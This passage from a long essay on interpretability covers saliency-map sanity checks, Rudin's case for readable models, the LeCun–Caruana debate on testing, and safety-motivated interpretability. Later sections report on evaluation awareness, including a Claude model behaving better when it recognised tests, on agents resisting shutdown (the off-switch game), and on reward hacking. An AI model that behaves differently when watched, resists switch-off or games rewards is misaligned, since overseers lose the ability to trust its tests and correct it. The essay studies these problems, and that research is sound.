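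The simplest method, which calculates how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. So did GradCAM, which works from the network's last image-processing layer and gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that traces outlines. A doctor who used such a map to check a network would see a convincing outline of the organ even if the network had learned nothing.

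Some other methods had mixed results. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies its scores by the brightness of the pixels, so the picture itself stays visible in the map. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several parts of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the scores had changed so much that positive and negative contributions no longer matched the originals. Anyone who judged the maps by eye would have missed this change. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) draws attention to these disagreements between how the maps look and their scores.

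Critics replied that the tests may have failed some methods unfairly. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, nearly any method will highlight the object, whether or not the network is trained. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) re-examined the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised version that combined several objects in one image, so that a trained network had to attend to some and ignore others. Guided backpropagation's failure in 2018 still proves that an untrained network can produce a plausible map, but the method passed the revised version, so the failure doesn't prove that its maps never depend on the network's training. Passing is also weak evidence that a method's maps are accurate, since they can change with the network and still misrepresent it.

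Researchers haven't settled on a better test. The 2023 paper on object detectors also cites work that found common measures of faithfulness unreliable. Many papers that claim to test faithfulness may therefore not have tested it well.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who has built readable models for hospitals, courts and power companies, thought better tests would not be enough. She argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start.

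Her most general argument was that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation or the model.

This argument goes too far, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. Someone might explain that a network predicted a low risk for a patient partly because she has asthma. That leaves out nearly everything the network computed, but it is true if the predicted risk rises when asthma is removed from her record. Ribeiro and colleagues had also proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the black box on inputs similar to the case being explained, so that a user could see when to distrust the explanation. Rudin's argument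 does show that no short explanation can substitute for a complex model in every case.

Rudin's example from the courts is more convincing. Judges in the United States used COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A substitute model can reproduce a black box's predictions from inputs that the black box never uses. She suggested calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. LIME is less prone to this error because it alters the inputs that the black box receives, and altering one that the black box ignores does not change the prediction.

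Rudin also showed that an explanation can be accurate and nearly useless. In her example, a saliency map explaining why a network classified a photograph as a husky looked almost the same as the map for why it might be a flute. Both highlighted the dog's face, but neither indicated how the network used it. She criticised researchers for publishing only the map for the correct answer, which hides this problem.

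Her other objections were practical. COMPAS scores do not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges may not know this, but they could see it at once in a readable model. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one. That is a good argument against long forms, but a linear model with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

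Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021) predicts that such a rule would nearly eliminate black boxes from these decisions. Proving this is probably impossible, since failing to find such a model doesn't show that none exists. Readable models also don't automatically protect people. In the apartment-price experiments, participants who saw the model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. The doctors in the pneumonia project did better with a readable rule, but they discussed it at a meeting, with no patient waiting for a decision.

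### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Following Rudin's proposal would sacrifice little accuracy if she was right that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is mostly a myth. She made this claim mainly about data with meaningful inputs, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income. For such data, she wrote, simple models often do about as well as complex ones once analysts have prepared the inputs carefully. Her strongest example was a model with three if-then rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, which predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

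She added that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and retraining them. Comparisons on a fixed dataset don't measure this benefit. She also criticised a well-known DARPA diagram, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain, because it was not based on data.

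The claims of Ribeiro and colleagues conflict less with those of Rudin and Caruana than they seem to, because Ribeiro and colleagues had based their argument on text and images, while Rudin and Caruana mostly used tables of named measurements. Caruana himself began his Barcelona abstract by saying that engineers must often trade accuracy for intelligibility. He presented the GA²M as a way to avoid most of the loss in accuracy.

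*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives evidence in favour of readable models for tabular data. It reports that additive models are still competitive with neural networks on such data, particularly when the dataset is small, and that ensembles of boosted trees generally beat deep networks. A hospital that chooses a readable model over a black box is therefore more likely to be giving up an ensemble of trees than a deep network.

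In the largest test, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) ran a new additive model with pair terms on 300 datasets for *Rethinking GA2Ms*. It ranked in the top third of about thirty models and performed comparably to the leading tree ensembles. They also removed regions of the training data from 40 datasets and tested the models on those regions. The additive model lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading tree ensemble. They designed the additive model themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. They cite one by Kruschel and colleagues, in which seven kinds of additive model had accuracy competitive with that of five black boxes on 20 datasets.

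The 2026 model is also much harder to read than the one for pneumonia. It starts with a term for every pair of its 46 inputs, so a doctor could have to read up to 1,035 coloured grids instead of ten. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a version without pairs did worse. The trade-off between accuracy and readability therefore now exists partly among additive models, where a few more points of accuracy can require hundreds more graphs.

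Additive models cannot replace the deep networks that handle language, speech and photographs. A hospital that predicts deaths from a table of test results can usually choose a readable model and lose little accuracy. If it wants a system to read X-rays directly or summarise doctors' notes, it will almost certainly need a deep network, and will then have to rely on explanations whose faithfulness is still difficult to check.

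## The view that testing is enough, and the debate of December 2017

A hospital that needs a deep network to read X-rays could also rely on thorough testing instead of explaining the network. Yann LeCun defended this choice in the debate that closed the Long Beach symposium, arguing against Rich Caruana that machine learning does not need interpretability. LeCun was Facebook's director of AI research and a professor at New York University, and had done much to develop the networks that recognise images.

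### The speakers and the record

Patrice Simard, who like Caruana worked at Microsoft, took Caruana's side. LeCun's partner was reportedly Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University, but NIPS's official listing, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), includes only the other three speakers.

The written accounts of the debate are mostly second-hand. The statistician Dan Simpson criticized LeCun in a January 2018 post, but he knew of no recording and relied on a summary posted on Twitter. One of his readers then linked to a recording, and another corrected parts of the summary. Together, these accounts paraphrase LeCun's and Caruana's main points but include almost nothing of what Simard and the fourth speaker said. In *My NIPS write up*, a data scientist who attended describes the audience's excitement at the "celebrities" on stage, but not their arguments. The Future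 of Life Institute's attendee found the debate "somewhat sloppy but entertaining".

LeCun had already argued about understanding that week with Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher who had said in an award speech that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), Rahimi worried that people were building systems for healthcare and public debate with methods that worked for reasons nobody knew. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineers have nearly always built things before anyone had a theory of them. He blamed attitudes like Rahimi's for researchers' neglect of neural networks in the 1980s. Rahimi softened his demand within hours and said he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems.

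The two disputes are distinct, though easy to confuse. Rahimi wanted to know why training methods work in general, and a doctor could have a complete theory of that and still not know why one model rated her patient as low-risk. But LeCun answered both demands in much the same way, arguing that good results can justify using a tool before anyone understands it.

### LeCun's case

LeCun's argument has three premises:

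1. People already rely on drugs and on human experts whose workings nobody can explain.
2. What earns this trust is careful testing.
3. A black box that does better in careful tests than a readable model will save more lives.

If all of these are true, a hospital that insists on a readable model will lose patients it could have saved, even though testing could have provided any assurance the readable model gives.

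LeCun's example of a drug was aspirin, which Bayer had sold since 1899, though nobody knew how it worked until about 1970. He gave an example of a human expert in 2023, in a discussion hosted by Nabla, a company that sells AI software to doctors. According to Nabla's *AI in Healthcare* (2023), he said that a passenger trusts a cab driver's brain without being able to explain it, and that if people could explain driving, engineers would already have built convincing self-driving cars. He thought people's explanations of their own decisions were "mostly rationalizations".

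The cab driver is a weaker example than aspirin, because the driving test accounts for only a small part of the trust placed in the driver. The test lasts under an hour and covers a few streets. Examiners can accept so little evidence because they already know a lot about people in general. Someone who handles junctions well in daylight will almost certainly also recognise a child in the road at dusk, and has no wish to crash. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about a neural network, so it would take far more testing to justify the same trust in one.

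The premise about accuracy is plainly true in some cases. At the same conference a year later, the person announcing the results of the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge asked an audience of hundreds to imagine that they needed surgery for cancer. They could choose a human surgeon, who could answer any question but had a 15% chance of killing them, or a robot, which had a 2% chance of killing them but could not explain anything. All but one person chose the robot. That choice seems reasonable, since over a thousand operations the robot would kill 20 patients and the surgeon 150.

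Rudin, whose team had entered the challenge, objected that the question didn't explain why the robot had to be a black box or which patients the two death rates had been measured on. Entrants in the challenge had to predict which borrowers would default and then explain the black box that made the predictions. Her team found that a deep network and simpler methods differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and submitted a readable model instead. *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse* (2021) supports her view, though it acknowledges that simple models have yet to catch up in some fields. LeCun's third premise therefore applies much better to X-rays and speech than to tables of patient records.

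LeCun had also argued earlier that interpretability would become less useful as the technology improved. Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, heard him speak at a 2015 symposium on the social effects of machine learning. She reports in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) that he thought the main advantage of interpretability was robustness, meaning that a model keeps working when conditions change. He expected better transfer learning, which carries over what a model has learned in one setting to another, to provide robustness without making models less effective. Percy Liang, of Stanford, answered that people outside the field needed to know what these systems were doing. That reason would apply even to a perfectly robust model, because a borrower it turned down might still want to know why.

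### Caruana's reply

In the 2017 debate, Caruana disputed the premise about testing. According to a summary by one of Simpson's readers, he argued that some faults in the testing show up only if people can interpret the results. His example was the pneumonia data, where a model scored better on held-out patients if it had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. LeCun conceded only that people have to be careful when they test.

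Even with this concession, testers need to know what to be careful about. Nobody on the pneumonia project had a reason to check the predictions for asthma patients separately until they saw a readable rule about those patients. This is presumably why Caruana, in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, later listed validating and editing a model, as well as understanding it, among the things that matter in healthcare.

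LeCun could have given a good answer by pointing out that a randomised trial compares what happens to patients, whatever the cause, so nobody has to guess the fault in advance. The written accounts don't record whether he did.

### A model that passes its test and then fails

Suppose 10,000 people with stomach pain come to an emergency department in a year, and 500 of them become seriously ill within two days. Junior doctors examine everyone and call a senior doctor when a patient worries them. They call one for 1,000 patients, including 400 of the 500 who become seriously ill. The hospital trains a network on its records to predict who will become seriously ill. One of the inputs is whether a senior doctor came, and the network learns to rely on it almost entirely.

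On 10,000 held-out records, the network flags 1,000 patients and finds 400 of the 500 who became seriously ill. A readable model that uses pulse, temperature and blood tests also flags 1,000 patients but finds only 300. The network would still find more of the seriously ill patients on a million records, because those would all come from a hospital where junior doctors decided when to call for help.

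The hospital now uses the network to choose which patients a senior doctor sees. Junior doctors stop calling, so the crucial input is "no" for every patient when the network makes its prediction. From the weak signals that remain, it identifies only 100 of the 500 seriously ill patients. Suppose that 10% of them die if a senior doctor sees them early, and 30% if not. Before the change, 70 died each year (400 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.3). After it, 130 do (100 × 0.1 + 400 × 0.3).

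| Who chooses the patients for a senior doctor | Seriously ill patients found in old records, of 500 | Found in actual use, of 500 | Deaths in actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctors | 400 | 400 | 70 |
| Readable model | 300 | 300 | 90 |
| Network | 400 | 100 | 130 |

Using the readable model would also cause deaths in this case. The held-out test compared the two models with each other but not with the junior doctors, whose judgement the network had merely copied.

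Many hospitals would first run the network silently, with nobody seeing its predictions for new patients. That would not reveal the problem, because junior doctors would go on calling their seniors as before. The hospital needs a randomised trial in which staff act on the predictions. It would be best to randomise whole hospitals, since junior doctors who stop calling about some of their patients may stop calling about the rest. With 10,000 patients in each group, the expected number of deaths would be about 70 without the network and 130 with it. The standard deviation of the difference due to chance would be about √(70 + 130), or 14, so the expected gap of 60 is more than four standard deviations. Differences between the hospitals would add some uncertainty, but the trial would very probably reveal the problem.

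LeCun is therefore right that a trial can find a fault nobody suspected. But even if monitors stopped the trial halfway, after about 35 deaths in one group and 65 in the other, some 30 extra patients would already have died. Someone who could read the model would have seen a large weight on the senior doctor's visit and could have asked what would happen when the visits stopped.

Testers with only the black box could also have found the fault safely. If they had changed that input to "no" in every old record, the share of ill patients detected would have dropped from 80% to 20%. But they would first have had to suspect that input, perhaps among hundreds. An explanation method such as SHAP could have pointed them to it, and the altered records would then have confirmed the suspicion even if they doubted the method's faithfulness.

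### Harms that a trial would miss

Suppose the network also misjudges patients with a rare hormone disorder, and that these errors kill one in every 20,000 people it assesses. The chance that no such death occurs among the trial's 10,000 patients is (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 61%. If one did occur, it would not stand out among the other deaths. Yet if hospitals across the country used the network to assess two million patients a year, about a hundred of them would die this way.

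Statisticians have a rough rule that if a harm does not occur among n patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The figure comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no cases. With 10,000 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 600 people a year among two million.

A trial can also end too early. If it counts only deaths within thirty days, it will miss a patient who was sent home with an undetected tumour and died two years later. It will also miss any loss of skill among junior doctors who no longer practise deciding which patients to worry about, since that loss might take years.

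Reading the model would help with only some of these harms. A specialist might notice that the network treats a low sodium level as harmless and think of the hormone disorder. But reading the model would not show that junior doctors were losing their skill, because that harm comes from how people use the network.

Aspirin has a similar history. Doctors gave it to children for decades before researchers, around 1980, linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness of the brain and liver. Scientists had worked out in 1971 how aspirin relieves pain, but this did not alert them to the danger. Researchers found the link by comparing children who had fallen ill with children who had not. The case counts against the view that trials are enough, but it also gives little support to Caruana's argument. It mainly supports continued monitoring after a product is on sale.

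### The quarrel over clinical trials

Simpson criticized LeCun's account of how medicine tests drugs. He took LeCun to be saying that researchers try a drug on people and hope that not too many die. Simpson called the claim provably false and thought a basic course in statistical design was enough to refute it. Trial designers plan for deaths and side effects from the start and stop a trial if too many people die.

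Several of his readers defended LeCun. One wrote that LeCun had in fact described testing in stages, beginning with animals, and had said that researchers stop a trial early if too many patients die or if the drug is very successful. This reader took LeCun's main point to be that testing is what matters in the end, and found that hard to dispute. Another pointed out that trials do put people at risk, especially when participants are already very sick, and that good design can reduce the risk but not remove it. A third added that no trial is sensitive enough to detect a small harm from a drug that a tenth of the population takes for forty years.

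Simpson accepted that relying on a short quotation was part of the problem. He replied that dealing with deaths was central to the design and ethics of trials, and that he had seen little of either in predictive AI.

On this evidence, the readers were right about what LeCun had said, and Simpson had written that LeCun probably knew how trials work. But Simpson's reply is a serious objection, because LeCun's case assumes that people will test models about as strictly as drugs, and they often haven't. At the 2023 discussion with LeCun, the cardiologist Eric Topol agreed that accuracy matters more than explanation, but according to Nabla he deplored the lack of solid evidence for the many medical algorithms that the US regulator had already cleared. Drug research is also an imperfect standard, and one of Simpson's readers complained that its researchers too often publish only favourable results.

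Simpson himself thought the need for interpretability depends on what it takes to get new data. A program that plays the board game Go can easily play as many games as its designers like, so they have no reason to interpret it. In the fields he worked in, new data came at a scientific or human cost, or was impossible to get, and people who couldn't interpret a model couldn't check whether its predictions made sense. This fits the emergency department well, because hospitals could only learn how the network behaved in use by treating patients with it. It also narrows the exception that Doshi-Velez and Kim made for systems that people have tested thoroughly in real use, because somebody has to bear the risk of that testing first.

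### The drug comparison since 2017

The argument from drugs has remained popular, particularly in medicine. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, restated it in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). He said doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs and don't fully know how most of them work, but randomised trials have convinced them that the drugs help. He thought "judicious testing should be enough" for AI models too.

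Shah described a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from whether a priest had visited the patient. Doctors might reject such a model because a priest's visit doesn't cause death. Shah thought that would be a mistake if the hospital used the predictions to decide when to call the family, since staff would need to know only that the model was usually right. The priest's visit is a shortcut, like the senior doctor's visit in the emergency department, but it does no harm in this use. If the hospital used the same model to decide who should get intensive care, it could overlook patients who hadn't seen a priest but whom doctors might still save. A test result therefore supports only the use that somebody tested, which limits both Shah's argument and the doctors' objection.

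He made an exception for computers that automatically deny people loans, bail, housing or job interviews, where he wanted the law to require a causal explanation. His reason was fairness, which a trial that counts correct predictions does not measure. He also used the apartment-price experiments to argue that explanations can backfire, because people who saw a model's weights were more likely to accept an obvious mistake. This is a fair warning about showing explanations to people who have to make quick decisions, but it is less relevant to Caruana's proposal that experts study a model before anyone uses it.

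*Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of researchers' answers to set questions, includes a more exact version of the drug argument. Kyunghyun Cho, who works on antibody design at the drug company Genentech, agreed that trials can establish that a treatment works when nobody knows the mechanism, but only for a particular condition in a particular population. Scientists who also know the mechanism can guess more accurately which other patients the drug will help, so further trials take less effort and there are fewer surprises. Cho concluded that interpretability is extremely useful but may not be necessary.

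His point applies to the emergency department. Suppose the trial had taken place in hospitals where junior doctors kept calling their seniors regardless of what the network predicted. The network would have done well, and a small rural clinic with no senior doctor might have bought it because of that result. Anyone who knew what the network relied on could have told the clinic that it would fail there. Without that knowledge, the clinic would need to run its own trial.

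Cho also doubted that machine-learning researchers test properly for changes of this kind. They usually build a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, and adjust their methods until they do well on it. Knowledge of the changed conditions then influences the choice of method, so a good score is little evidence that the method can handle changes nobody anticipated. He wanted researchers to first specify the kind of change they have in mind, and to settle on a method before testing it.

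Others in the collection disagreed about how much understanding people need. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, said that he boards aeroplanes without knowing how their software works, and would accept deep networks if someone could certify them for a particular use. But the engineers who certify aircraft software can read it, so his example shows only that passengers don't need to. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell considered interpretability essential for judging whether a system is robust. She expected studying mechanisms to reveal abilities and limits that nobody could discover from behaviour alone. She also rejected the suggestion that language models can simply explain themselves in words. People explain their own reasoning imperfectly, but she thought they could really reflect on it, and that the models of 2023 could not.

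Engineers can run a model on a million old records overnight without hurting anyone, which no drug company can do with a new pill. But a pill contains the same molecule years after its trial, whereas a company may retrain its model every month, and the hospital's habits may change even if the model doesn't. Nobody can run a large trial for each new version, so hospitals would have to decide which changes are important enough to need one. That decision is easier if someone knows what the model relies on.

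### Models that recognise a test

People who rely on tests also assume that what they test will behave the same way afterwards. This is reasonable for a pill, and for a pneumonia model with 46 inputs, none of which indicates whether the patient is real. The assumption is less safe for large language models, which can work out from the wording of a request that it is probably a test.

In 2025, Joe Needham and four colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of a model using tools to carry out a task than on ordinary conversation.

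A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act differently in one, but Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, has more direct evidence that this can happen. During some safety tests, the model wrote that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity connected with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on recognising that it was being tested. The evidence is only suggestive, because the effect was limited to certain tests and suppressing internal activity can disturb a model in other ways.

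For models like these, LeCun's premise that careful testing justifies trust is weaker than it was in 2017. A language model could pass every test in a large collection and still behave differently with real users, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

This doesn't show that interpretability can fill the gap, and better tests might. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise a laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, without reading the software. Developers can similarly make their tests harder to distinguish from real use, or monitor what a model does after release. Interpretability methods may also miss what matters, so people need some way to check them. Anthropic's researchers still had to test Claude's behaviour to learn what suppressing the activity had changed.

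## The view that interpretability should serve safety

People who worried about dangerous machines wanted to see inside them long before the four workshops. In 1977 the philosopher Margaret Boden asked for programs that people could read, to "keep control in human hands". In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with long-term risks from AI, collected many such arguments in an essay, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. The essay sets out the common view that testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but that people who can also inspect a system have more ways to check it.

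One of these is formal verification, in which engineers write down exactly what a program must do and then prove mathematically that it does so. They had already verified parts of flight-control systems and pacemakers. Formal verification suits some logic-based AI, whose programmers write its knowledge and reasoning as explicit statements, but it doesn't suit neural networks. Since neural networks were also among the most powerful methods, the essay's author saw a conflict between capability and transparency. He wanted reliability to come first in safety-critical systems, especially artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can do. He suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones transparent.

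He cautioned that a proof covers only the conditions somebody thought to specify, and that engineers rarely prove more than a small part of a system. In one much-cited project, engineers applied formal methods to only about a tenth of the system. He also doubted that logic-based systems stay transparent as they grow. A person might follow 200 rules more easily than a statistical network with 200 nodes, but perhaps not 100,000 rules more easily than 100,000 nodes. Some of a system's transparency may also come from the software people use to inspect it.

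Companies have since built their most capable systems from neural networks, so investing in logic-based alternatives now looks much less promising than it did in 2013. Researchers are still trying to make opaque methods transparent, as many people at the four meetings were, though seldom with AGI in mind.

### Safety as risk and uncertainty

Kush Varshney of IBM, who helped to organise both WHI meetings, was concerned with systems already in use. Five months before the first meeting, he complained in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) that nobody had examined machine learning with a precise definition of safety. He took one from safety engineering, which defines safety as reducing both the *risk* and the *epistemic uncertainty* of harmful events. An unwanted event counts as harmful only if the damage to people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected damage when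 the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty means that people don't know the probabilities, though they could in principle find them out. A hospital faces a risk if it knows that a dye used in scans harms 2 patients in 1,000, but it faces epistemic uncertainty with a new dye that nobody has tried on pregnant women.

Ordinary training deals only with risk. The algorithm looks for the model h with the lowest average loss on m training examples,

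R(h) = (1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where L measures how far the prediction h(xᵢ) is from the correct answer yᵢ. A low average is reassuring if future cases come from the same source, there are a great many of them, and L reflects what an error costs somebody. Varshney pointed out that all of these can fail. The records may come from a different population, or contain hardly any patients of some kind. A clinic may use the model on only a handful of people, so a good average is little comfort to any of them.

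He divided applications into two types and argued that only Type A needs special attention to safety. Type A includes diagnosis, lending and sentencing, where errors can ruin lives and data are often unrepresentative. Type B includes choosing the top story on a news site, where errors do little harm and companies can test on millions of clicks. Later that year, in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) considered an advertising system that shows someone a worse-paid job than they could have had. They decided this was not a safety issue because the harm was delayed and hypothetical. That judgment seems too hasty, for the same reason that Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemption for ad servers does.

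Varshney then borrowed four strategies that engineers use for making things safe:

| Strategy | Example from engineering | Version for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Keep hydrogen out of an airship | Use a readable model, and leave out inputs that don't cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves | Build a structure to bear more than its expected load | Choose the model that does least badly if conditions turn out unfavourable |
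| Safe fail | A switch that stops a train if the driver lets go | Let the model decline to predict, and pass the case to a person |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and warning signs | Publish code and data, and design software that warns inexperienced users |

For safety reserves, let θ be the unknown conditions, R(h, θ) the risk of model h under them, and R*(θ) the lowest risk any model could achieve if those conditions were known. Engineers choose h to minimise the largest value of R(h, θ)/R*(θ). Suppose the best achievable error is 5% in city hospitals and 10% in rural ones, and nobody knows where a model will be used. Model A has errors of 6% and 20%, so its ratios are 1.2 and 2. Model B has errors of 8% and 12%, so its ratios are 1.6 and 1.2. B is the safer choice because its worst ratio is lower, and engineers can work this out without understanding either model. A developer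 who tested only in cities would prefer A.

Interpretability belongs to the first strategy. Varshney had helped to build a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign within six months, and his team insisted on readable rules. When the team read the rules, they found that several useful inputs came from contracts that required people to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. That pattern would not continue, so it could not help predict future resignations. The same project used safe fail for employees unlike anyone in the data, such as one in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. The team had these cases inspected by hand.

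Varshney and Alemzadeh did not count explanations added to a black box as inherently safe design, because the explanation "is not the decision rule that is actually used". Rudin made much the same objection in 2018. But Varshney and Alemzadeh's comparison with the airship makes readable models seem safer than they are. An airship without hydrogen can't have a hydrogen fire, whereas a readable model still contains every bad pattern that its readers overlook. Reading a model is a kind of inspection, and it makes the system safer only when somebody recognises a fault and removes it.

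### Looking for an off switch inside an agent

Viktoriya Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the case for long-term safety at Long Beach. According to the institute's account of her talk, she argued that better understanding could help ensure that safe behaviour carries over to new situations, and help find the cause of unsafe behaviour. Most of her examples concerned agents, which are systems that choose a series of actions to earn a high score, called the reward.

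An agent may learn to resist being switched off, since it earns no more reward once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) analyses when an agent would have a reason not to disable its off switch. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for an owner who knows which case applies and stops only bad actions, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it does best by leaving the decision to the owner. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, waiting gains nothing, and it is worse than acting if the owner often presses the switch by mistake.

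Developers can't easily tell from an agent's behaviour which of these situations they are in. Krakovna wanted them to look inside the agent for representations that correspond to an off switch, and to check whether it uses them in its decisions. Engineers could record the internal values of a cleaning robot's network in thousands of scenes, half of them with a person reaching for the switch. If a simple model can tell the two halves apart from those values alone, the network has information about the switch. This is not alarming in itself, because the robot may need the switch's location to avoid bumping it. The engineers would next have to alter the information and see whether the robot acts differently, for example by no longer backing against a wall when someone approaches. Failing to find such information would not prove much, since the network could hold it in a form that their method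 misses.

Krakovna proposed a similar search for irreversible states, such as "broken" or "stuck". An agent that knocks over a vase can't put it back together, and researchers who want to prevent such side effects would benefit from knowing whether the agent distinguishes damage it can undo from damage it can't. She noted that this search would be difficult because researchers mostly studied a network's representations by making pictures of them, and irreversibility is hard to draw.

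Krakovna next proposed using explanations of single decisions to check whether an agent relies on quirks of its training environment. A robot that always trained in rooms with a blue mat by the stairs might learn to avoid the mat instead of the stairs, and would then fall in a house without a mat. LIME exposed the same fault in the snow-detecting classifier, but an agent can do more damage because each action changes the situation it faces next. Krakovna also wanted to know whether signs of a nearby dangerous state influenced the agent's choices.

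Finally, she wanted to ask how an agent that can explain its actions in words would account for disabling its off switch, or for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the designers intended. OpenAI had demonstrated reward hacking a year earlier with a boat-racing game, a demonstration that Krakovna (2016) found entertaining and instructive. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race.

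### A definition based on safety

Krakovna thought that safety could also help interpretability researchers, who were still arguing that evening about what interpretability was and whether anyone needed it. She reasoned that people want to understand AI systems partly because the systems make mistakes, and would care less if the systems never did. She proposed that, from a safety perspective, "interpretability" could mean understanding that helps people ensure their systems are safe.

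This definition does give interpretability a purpose, which Lipton had found missing from most work on the subject. A researcher who adopts it can ask which accident a given method would help to prevent. Rudner and Toner (2021) later took a similar approach in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, which introduces interpretability as a means to assurance, meaning confidence that a system will work as intended.

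Krakovna's definition leaves out too much to be a general one, though. The Barcelona organisers wanted to learn what drives crime, and they could have learned that from their model even if there were no danger to prevent. The definition also fits fairness poorly, since even a perfectly reliable lender may owe a borrower reasons. But Krakovna said only that the wish for interpretability comes "to some extent" from the fallibility of AI systems, and she offered the definition from the safety perspective, so these cases limit where it applies more than they refute her.

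A bigger difficulty is that nobody can apply the definition without first knowing whether a method makes a system safer. If researchers simply assume that it does, the claim that interpretability helps safety becomes true by definition, so they need a separate measure of success. They could plant faults in some models and see whether investigators find more of them with the method than without it. If 10 of 20 models have faults, and investigators identify 4 of these with ordinary tests and 7 when they can also inspect the internals, the method has helped them identify 3 more, provided it has not also led them to label more of the sound models faulty.

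### How transparency can do harm

Four months before Krakovna's talk, Adrian Weller told the WHI audience in Sydney that more transparency is sometimes worse. In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) lists eight kinds of transparency and asks who receives the explanation and who benefits in each case. Developers want to debug a system, a convicted person wants to challenge a sentence, and car crash investigators want to trace each step that led to the crash. Such explanations generally serve society if they are faithful. But a company may also explain a prediction to make customers feel comfortable and keep using its product, or recommend a purchase with a reason chosen to make them click. The company then benefits from an explanation given to the customer. Even faithful explanations can mislead in this way, because the company can pick the most flattering of many true ones.

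Weller worried that companies could soothe users with empty explanations, and illustrated the danger with a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked people queuing for a library copy machine if she could go first. With no reason given, 60% agreed. When she added "because I'm in a rush", 94% did. But 93% also agreed when she said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. When she had twenty pages to copy instead of five, however, the empty reason worked no better than none, while the real one still helped. People apparently paid attention when more was at stake, so the result supports Weller's worry mainly for decisions that users consider trivial.

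Krakovna's idea of asking an agent to explain itself faces the same problem. Training an agent to win people's approval can favour explanations that reassure them, whatever the agent has done. On Weller's account, the overseer who reads such an explanation is its audience but not necessarily its beneficiary.

Accurate information can also do harm when everyone has it. In an example Weller took from the mathematician Frank Kelly, six cars choose between two routes. Each route has one stretch that takes 10 minutes per car using it and another that takes 50 minutes plus one minute per car. Three cars take each route, so every trip lasts 10 × 3 + 50 + 3 = 83 minutes. The drivers then learn of a link between the routes that lets them use both of the 10-minutes-per-car stretches. The link itself takes 10 minutes plus one minute per car. The first driver to try it needs 30 + 11 + 40 = 81 minutes,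 which is two minutes faster. Others follow until two cars use each of the three possible paths. Every trip then takes 10 × 4 + 50 + 2 = 92 minutes, nine minutes longer than before the drivers learned of the link.

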